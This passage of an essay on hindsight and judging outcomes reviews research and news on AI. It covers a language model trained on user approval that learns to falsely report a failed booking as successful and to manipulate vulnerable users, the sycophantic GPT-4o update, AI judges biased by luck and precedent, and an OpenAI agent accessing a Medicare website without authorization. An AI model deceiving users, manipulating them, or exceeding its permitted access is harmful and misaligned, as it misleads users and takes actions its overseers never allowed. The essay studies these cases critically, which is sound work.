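Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, so they left open whether an AI should follow the earlier judgment, the later one or neither. It can therefore be hard to separate learning from other kinds of change even without a catastrophe or an AI that influences anyone. When one type of AI model predicted people's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one.

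### Better ideas or kinder judges

If a system's ratings rise, the system may have improved or its judges may have become more generous. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) checked which had happened by asking 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea. Between rounds, the team adjusted its AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the next six AI-generated ideas.

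The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. That looked like progress, but the score of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44. The corrected gain is

(A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where A is the average score of the AI's ideas in each round and C is the score of the unchanged idea. This comes to 0.29 − 0.44, or about −0.15, so the apparent improvement disappears.

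The paper's title overstates the evidence. The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, and the corrected gain is just as uncertain. The study does clearly show that individual ratings are noisy. A researcher's score for the same idea would have to move by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. The researchers' criteria seemed steadier, because the importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

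### Training on users' approval

Noise in ratings doesn't necessarily favour any particular answer, but a system trained on approval can learn to push its ratings up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly let a language model chat with the users and retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training.

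In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

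The harm could also be limited to a small group of users. In a setting that resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward encouragement of bad habits. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

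In another setting, simulated users were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training led the model to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The ratings came after the outcome, as in RLHS, but training on them made the advice worse because the pleasure came before the harm. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that hindsight only helps if the evaluator waits until the important consequences have occurred.

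The trained model also produced rationalizations. When Williams and colleagues asked it to justify harmful replies it had given, it described them as harmless. When they had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always cited the user's well-being. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but these rationalizations are weak evidence of a human-like motive, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at a reply.

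The experiment also could not test an important prediction of the formal models, that influence should become more worthwhile when training takes more future steps into account. Training with horizons of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether it does.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would give a reply a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a language model with different weights on this prediction and randomly assigned users to them. Compared with the version with zero weight, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts and the version with the largest weight received 28% more.

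The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly in the moderate version. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model ended replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often use hearts to close a conversation. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But people can keep using a product that is bad for them, so this doesn't show that hearts measured a benefit.

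### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The withdrawal began on 28 April, three days after the company finished releasing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

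OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but the evidence is less clear than an experiment would provide, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

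Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". Hindsight bias could make the testers' unease look like an obvious warning, since testers may well have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, and the company doesn't report how often they do. It is easier to criticize OpenAI for having no test for sycophancy in its release process, because it had already discussed that risk in GPT-4o.

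As with the televisions, the later verdict was better than the earlier one, because two days of wider use revealed what the small trial had missed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that users soon tire of. But if the company measures satisfaction after months of daily use, the incentive to influence users returns.

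### When an AI changes the rater

There is direct evidence that using an AI system can change how people judge things. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The experiment had three stages:

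1. Fifty people judged 53% of the sets to be more sad, a slight bias.
2. An image-recognition system trained on their answers judged 65% to be more sad.
3. Another 50 people, who were almost unbiased at first (49.9%), saw the system's answer each time after giving their own. Their "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% by the end.

The people in the third stage gave their own answer to each set before seeing the system's, so they had picked up its bias and were not simply copying its answers. When the researchers replaced the system with people, bias did not increase in this way.

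An AI can improve people's judgment in the same way. In another task, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one made them more biased. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking people whether an AI has changed their judgment is therefore not a reliable check.

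Glickman and Sharot could tell improvement from distortion because they knew how many dots were moving to the right. Nobody has a comparable correct answer for who should get a kidney. Their tasks also mostly tested perception, which may be easier to shift than people's values.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a more recent experiment that bears more directly on values, published by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else, and made them trust and prefer the AI more. A company that trained on those users' approval would therefore be rewarding replies that worsened users' intentions towards others as well as making them favor the AI, without any input from the other person in the conflict.

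Ratings from actual use suggest a similar danger. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. The most serious level of risk for false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with the potential for any of these harms at a higher rate than the baseline.

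A situation can have potential for harm without causing any, as when a patient relies on a good doctor. Signs of actual harm were rarer than potential for harm. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs, such as expressions of regret, that a user had acted against their own values. An AI model classified the conversations, and the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

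*Who's in Charge?* found no case in which a user had actually made moral judgments that were not their own. This is only slightly reassuring, because the method depends on signs such as regret or resentment. People whose values had changed completely would feel neither, and might well give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

### The experiment nobody has run

Each of these studies covers only part of the sequence in which an AI changes people's values and an AI is then trained on those people's later approval.

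| Study | Did an AI change the raters? | Did training use their later ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | No, the requirements were fixed | Only simulated ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not known | No, only the first round |
| Williams and colleagues | Only simulated users | Only simulated ones |
| Han and colleagues | Not measured | No, only immediate reactions |
| Glickman and Sharot | Yes, mostly in perception | No |

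Wu also describes it as an open problem that a model's outputs may reshape the preferences developers use to train the next model. So far, the claim that training on later approval would reward an AI for changing people's values rests on formal models and separate experiments on each step. Those experiments make the claim plausible, but they don't show how large the effect would be or whether people's values would be hard to change.

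In a direct test, researchers would record what people value, randomly assign some of them to use an AI system for several months, and then ask everyone to judge the same outcomes. They could train one model on the users' judgments and another on the comparison group's, and see whether the models behave differently. Random assignment would provide the counterfactual that is missing for a famine or a war. It would still not settle which group judged better, since the users might have learned something. Such a study would also be slow and expensive, and deliberately exposing people to a manipulative system would raise the ethical problems that led Williams and colleagues to simulate their users.

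Companies that keep retraining a chatbot on feedback from long-standing users may already be running the second half of this experiment. Without a record of what these users valued before they started using it, a company can't tell whether approval is rising because the chatbot has improved or because users have grown used to it.

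## Tests of AI models as judges of decisions and tellers of history

Developers increasingly use AI models for the rating that training and testing require, and many people now learn about the past from AI-written answers. In tests, some models fault sound decisions that turned out badly by chance, and some describe past atrocities in softened language. Models have no career or country to defend, which might make them fairer judges of past decisions than people, but they learn from human writing.

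### Lessons from bad luck

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, often write a lesson after each run for later runs to read. If a run fails by chance, the agent may record a sound decision as the cause of the failure. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often such lessons change what an agent does next.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting a night's sales records. Each task had two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed that the better one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. Each test had four steps:

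1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent picked either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision).
2. The script assigned a success or a temporary error, and kept everything else about that decision the same.
3. A model wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.
4. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one saved note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

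The note could be the lesson, a lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. The session already included the log and the previous result, so the lesson added no new evidence about the tools.

After a chance failure of the better tool, sessions that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With the irrelevant fact, or with a lesson from a success, they did so only 0.4% of the time. To separate the lesson's effect from that of the bad news itself, Nakayashiki calculated

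(L_f − L_s) − (I_f − I_s)

L is the share choosing the worse tool after reading the lesson, and I is the share choosing it after reading the irrelevant fact. The letters f and s stand for a previous failure and a previous success. The result is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points.

That average covers 11 models that behaved very differently. The table shows how often each chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns are for lessons the models wrote under changed instructions.

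| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, with neutral instructions | Lesson, with a reminder to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
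| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one lesson, written after a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching at once to the other tool within the same run. In the next session, the model applied this advice to a new run, although the log recorded 309 successes in 365 runs for the better tool and 196 for the worse one. After a failed shipping request, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

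Some of the 11.2-point effect may not be error. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect for those tasks was 4.2 points. The effect was 18.1 points for tasks whose logs lacked that statement, but a careful person reading those logs might also have suspected that the tool had just broken.

Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the AI chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. This is mildly reassuring about how AI would judge catastrophes, because excusing a reckless leader means giving credit for good luck. But every session included a log that clearly identified the worse tool, and people who judge a famine or a war have no such log.

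ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that somebody did something wrong. The Levada Center's question about Stalin similarly assumed that he had "lofty goals". Nakayashiki tried using the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This cut the average rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 3.1%. The rate fell to 7.5% with the original instructions plus a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. However, every failure in the experiment was meaningless, so we can't tell whether agents with the new instructions would still learn from meaningful ones.

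A company might not find this weakness by testing whether its agent resists bad orders. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 almost never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, but lessons they had written themselves led them to choose it.

### Direct tests of hindsight and outcome bias

*Lessons from Luck* measured a later choice, but other researchers have tested models' judgments directly. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One tested hindsight in judging legal responsibility, and according to Nakayashiki the models showed a much larger effect than people do. How closely the models matched people varied across the experiments, and all four models are now long out of date.

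It would not be hard to test a newer model for hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a model predicts the judgment of evaluators who don't know a certain figure. One version of the prompt includes the figure. If this moves the model's prediction toward that figure, the model is overestimating what the evaluators could have known, as Fischhoff's participants did in his third experiment.

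Models may also rate options in ways that support their own initial choices, as Zhuang, Cao and colleagues found when they tested 19 models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. This bias matters when a company uses the same model to act and to judge the result. Criticism can have the opposite effect. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, found that agents often abandon correct work after a mistaken complaint.

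None of these tests had current AI models judge the simplest case, the heart operation that Aiyer and colleagues used, with only the patient's outcome changed between versions. The evidence that these models rate decisions by their results is therefore indirect.

### Verdicts already on file

An AI judge may also follow earlier verdicts, including wrong ones. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and similar claims, along with the written rules. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in three of six attempts. It never approved the request when it was also given three similar but weaker claims marked as denied, and approved it every time when the same three claims were marked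 as approved.

Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The rise was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues detected no such increase in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With a second set of similar cases, Sol's decisions shifted about 8 points away from the recorded ones.

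Following precedent often makes sense because it treats similar people alike. But these models had instructions to apply the written rules, and some of the recorded decisions broke those rules.

The past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models even when the cases didn't include recorded decisions. A borderline request did worse beside strong claims than beside weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest's having no running water. If models judge history in the same way, a massacre might seem more acceptable beside a larger one, but Yao and colleagues tested only customer claims.

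### Records written after the outcome

Hiding the outcome from a judge, whether human or AI, may not be enough if whoever wrote the record already knew it. Researchers often test AI models on medical cases adapted from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have made the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared these texts with a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded when the patient arrived. Four models chose a diagnosis from 50 categories and were right in 25.4% of cases using the arrival information, 39.7% using the usual kind of summary and 45.3% using the full discharge history.

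Deleting the names of diagnoses from the texts did not close the gap. Other words still pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena", a term for the black stools that internal bleeding can cause. Some of these details may have been known on arrival but missing from the reconstruction, which lacked the patient's own account of the illness. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Zhu and colleagues also suspected that the diagnosis leaked through the AI simulators that invent missing laboratory results for such tests, often with access to the diagnosis, but five preregistered tests found no such leak.

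Fischhoff found that knowing how a war ended changed which facts readers thought relevant. An author who knows the ending can select facts in the same way before the judge sees the account.

### How models describe contested events

Models also write such accounts themselves. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a "factual" account based on mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" account that a government or political movement had promoted. An AI model then turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. One version of each request was neutral, and another pushed for the revisionist account. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

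| Model | Answers that failed, neutral request | Answers that failed, revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When requests were neutral, answers that endorsed the revisionist account as true made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's failures, and at most about 1.3% of all its answers. A more common failure was fluent, professional prose that left out or softened the harm, which accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 44.3% of Mistral-7B's. Grok-3-mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid.

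Ortu and colleagues illustrate softening with a state-caused famine described as "agricultural difficulties" and a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict". Stanley Cohen would call this interpretive denial, and Walter Duranty used similar language in his reporting on the Soviet famine. A softened account can be harder to detect than a false one, because readers can check a false statement but may not notice an omission unless they already know about the event.

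Failures were most frequent in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least frequent in fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. Length probably explains some of this, because any writer has to leave out most of an event in a 280-character post.

Other failures look more like ignorance. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, a model described a burst dam that had killed hundreds of people. The accident was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The model's answer is badly wrong, but it doesn't play down the harm. All five models in the test were small or medium-sized and dated from 2025 or earlier, and larger models may make fewer such mistakes.

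Understating a harm is also different from saying it was necessary or worth it. The benchmark did not count justifications separately, so it is better evidence that models understate atrocities than that they rationalize them.

### Who decides what is factual

Ortu and colleagues wrote the reference accounts themselves, without professional historians, and acknowledge that their perspectives affected which events and sources they chose. One published sample entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account says the campaign began in 1968. Models failed on 38% of answers about Guinea and 11% of answers about Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a lack of English-language sources may explain high failure rates. A lack of sources also makes reference accounts harder to check, so some of the mistakes may be in the benchmark.

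China, Russia (including the Soviet Union), Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines account for 84% of the events. The United States and the United Kingdom account for two events each. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how models describe the conquests and famines that English-speaking officials defended, such as Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee.

The scoring rules also require the AI judges to fail answers that understate the harm but to accept casualty figures that are too high. A model that routinely exaggerated atrocities could therefore get an excellent score.

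A single "factual" account works well for the Holocaust, where the evidence is overwhelming and the opposing view is denial, but less well for counterfactual questions. Economists agree that millions died in the Soviet famine but disagree about how Russia would have developed without Stalin, so giving several views may be the most accurate way to answer the second question.

The failure rates depend heavily on the judge, too. One AI judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28%, but all three judges ranked Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last. Five graduate students in language technology checked 30 answers, and the AI judges' majority verdict matched theirs in 86% of cases. This gives the method some support, but it doesn't show that historians would agree with the AI judges.

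### Obeying a request or offering an account unasked

The failure rates of 81% to 97% come from requests that openly asked for a biased account, for example by telling the model to write from a patriotic perspective or to defend a country against false accusations. Ortu and colleagues call the result a "systemic robustness failure", which seems too strong. A student preparing for a debate or a novelist writing a propagandist's speech may have good reason to ask for such a text, and both know it is biased. The danger is mainly to other people, who may later read the text without knowing that someone asked for a biased account.

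It therefore matters whether the model presents the revisionist account as fact or as one side's argument. The benchmark's finer scale makes this distinction, but Ortu and colleagues report only pass-or-fail results for the biased requests, so we can't tell how many of those answers carried a warning.

The lower rates, from 11% to 32%, are more troubling in one respect, because those users had asked for accurate information and had no reason to expect a slanted answer. But even these rates include some failures in which the model did what the user asked. The neutral debate requests asked for arguments on both sides, and a model could fail by supplying them without saying which side the evidence supported.

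### Whether softened accounts could feed back into training

Softened accounts could in theory reinforce themselves. Readers might judge past harms more leniently, and developers might then train new models on those readers' ratings and writing, which would lead the new models to soften history further.

There is evidence that some models soften history, but none of these studies shows that this changes readers' opinions. Ortu and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers changed ordinary readers' views. Glickman and Sharot found that a biased AI system can bias the people who work with it, but they tested this mostly on judgments of faces and moving dots.

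Models could in principle warn readers about slanted passages, but they are not yet good at finding them. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six leading models to mark passages in 50 news articles that might trigger any of nine biases, including hindsight bias. The best model scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while two trained people scored 0.50 with each other. The people also found hindsight bias hard to pinpoint. They agreed better on which articles contained it than they did for any other bias, but worse on which words were responsible.

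The claim that readers' opinions affect training is also mostly conjecture. Developers do train models on users' ratings, but nobody has measured how much those ratings reflect opinions about past atrocities. Such opinions could also affect training through AI judges, which developers use to select training data, as Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *BIASSCOPE*. On a test they built to exploit the weaknesses of AI judges, four of five leading models did no better than guessing. This shows that AI judges can be misled, but not that they favour softened history.

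The evidence is better for a shorter loop with no human readers. Yao and colleagues reversed the decisions in a store of past cases and let a search program choose which cases DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would see. The model's decisions moved 25 points toward the false records. If a company added those decisions to the store, one wrong verdict could lead to others. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Nakayashiki ran repeated rounds, so they did not test whether such errors grow or die out. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol resisted the influence in both experiments, which suggests that the loop is avoidable.

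Models might also make people's view of the past more accurate. About 88% of the neutral answers on Russian and Soviet events passed the benchmark. The state pollster's survey found that many young Russians had never heard of Stalin's repressions, and a plain answer could inform some of them. But the benchmark did not test answers in Russian.

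## How the effects of AI are being judged now

People began judging AI before most of its effects had occurred. There has not yet been an AI catastrophe for a later generation to approve of in hindsight, so the public record consists of arguments about smaller harms and predicted ones. Some of these arguments closely resemble older defences of factories and conquests, but they are easier to test because many of the people they concern are still alive and can be asked.

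### Jobs that never appeared

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would imply. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes the findings. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 4.5% below the 33.4 million or so implied by the 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so missing white-collar jobs were never created, and the researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

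The figure of 1.5 million depends on a simple counterfactual that extrapolates earlier growth, much like the projection of the Tsarist economy beyond 1913. The researchers name AI as a possible cause but caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed. The Burning Glass Institute lists the report under a subtitle that omits this caution: "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

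A comparison between industries is better evidence that AI plays some part. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed. Interest rates affect every industry, but they may affect some heavy users of AI more than others.

Other economists have found less evidence of an effect from AI. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which has found no clear effect of AI across the economy so far.

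In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared employment and pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. They found no detectable effect on employment, but after 2023 real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7%. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for the highest earners. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. Their data end in 2025, so the later report may reflect a change that came after their study.

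Journalists have already reached opposite conclusions. Eleven weeks before the November report, The Economist ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here", according to *In the news*, the Burning Glass Institute's list of press articles.

### The case that it will be worth it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the optimistic case in a September 2024 essay. He wrote that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few centuries ago, but "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". In June 2025 he conceded that there would be hard parts, such as "whole classes of jobs going away", but he expected the world to grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before.

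Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) make the case in more detail in *Workforce in motion*, written for the consultancy McKinsey. They compare AI to earlier technologies such as steam and electricity, and point out that labour markets adjust to such changes by creating new work as well as losing old work. They estimate that over the next decade the US economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, and that the growing jobs could pay more on average. They also estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

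Altman is right that hardly anyone wants to be a lamplighter. This is partly because the lamplighters have died, and the people who might have followed them into the trade grew up with electric light and other ambitions. But approval of the trade's disappearance passes the rough test for telling learning from rationalizing, because a lamplighter in 1880 could have understood the appeal of brighter streets and an indoor job without adopting anyone else's values. The example is weak because it covers only the trade, not what happened to a fifty-year-old lamplighter who lost it.

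The first of the four claims implied by "it was worth it" is that the good result is real. For AI, much of that good result is still a forecast. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that AI's backers expect so much new wealth that nobody should worry too much about millions of layoffs. Ramírez and colleagues say only that the economy "could" create more jobs than it loses.

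Whether the harm causes the good result depends on which result people have in mind. If they mean higher profits, hiring fewer beginners contributes directly, because the employer saves their wages. If they mean a new medicine that AI helped to discover, the fact that a graduate couldn't find an office job contributed nothing to it, even though both came from the same technology.

The claim that no milder course exists looks weak, since several people are already proposing one. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. As Irwin and Brown describe the plan, revenue from AI's productivity gains would pay for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and related schemes, beginning in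 four states. Neither approach has proved itself at the scale Ramírez and colleagues have in mind, but anyone who says in 2040 that the losses were unavoidable will have to explain why these plans could not have worked.

The last claim is that the gain outweighs the harm to the people who lose out. In the McKinsey projection, more than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, and about 60% of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths. A clerk whose job disappears does not automatically become a nurse when the economy needs more nurses. During Engels' pause, too, many of the workers harmed by industrial growth died before wages caught up.

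People who never get hired are also unlikely to protest. A worker who loses a job knows what they lost and roughly when, but a graduate can't identify a job they would have got if a company had advertised it. The graduate may spend twenty years in another career and come to like it. If a pollster then asks whether AI harmed them, they may sincerely say no. They may be right, but they don't know what the other career would have been like.

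The organizations that supply the evidence have interests of their own, though this doesn't show that their figures are wrong. Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are partners of RAISE US, according to Boak. Its chief executive, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, warns of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Because RAISE US exists to help displaced workers, it has a reason to find many of them. Companies that sell AI have a reason to present displacement as something training can fix. McKinsey also has an interest, because it advises companies on such changes.

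### The Medicare breach

Judging a single accident raises a different problem, because a careless decision may do little harm. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent turned to the Medicare site, got in without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

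The news then travelled slowly:

- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- **On 10 September**, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- **On 11 September**, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
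- **On 15 September**, they confirmed that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard of the breach four days later.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. The information the agent took is now public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

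The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still condemned the incident. In September he told reporters that there had been no "broader compromises" but that it was "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On 10 November he called it "completely unacceptable", and said that its direct implications were "minor" but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

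Albanese's two judgments are compatible because one is about the outcome and the other is about conduct. Baron and Hershey's students had trouble separating the two. The conduct was OpenAI's decision to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach outside websites, with checks that took up to eight weeks to reveal a break-in. The mild outcome is weak evidence of whether that was wise. If one such breach in fifty reached patients' records (an invented figure), a company that judged its precautions by results would get an average of 49 reassuring results before the first bad one.

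But luck may not be the only reason the harm was small. The agent was looking for spending figures, so it had little use for anyone's medical history. OpenAI could also say in its defence that it found the breach through its own review and reported it. Hindsight bias is another reason for caution, because the published messages don't show what OpenAI's engineers expected before June.

The four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email are easier to judge, because by then OpenAI knew what had happened. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the unauthorized access and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

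The government had its own reasons to focus on OpenAI's conduct. Its agency had left the warning unread for a day and a half, and at the November press conference the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, praised the country's "really good cybersecurity protections" even though an AI agent had entered one of its websites without a password.

Australia now plans an AI safety regulator with the power to penalize companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks. A review also suggested a new criminal offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A court would therefore judge the company's precautions rather than the size of the damage. But the offence would apply only after harm had occurred, so a company that took equally poor precautions but was luckier would not be guilty. The independent checks matter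 more for that company because they can happen before any harm does.

Nobody has called the breach a blessing, but someone might once the new law is in force, much as Arne Duncan did with Hurricane Katrina. Information Age writes that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation in 2027, which suggests ministers already favoured it. If so, the breach may have hastened the law, but it would be hard to show that Australia needed it to get the law.

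### Arguments for letting AI replace us

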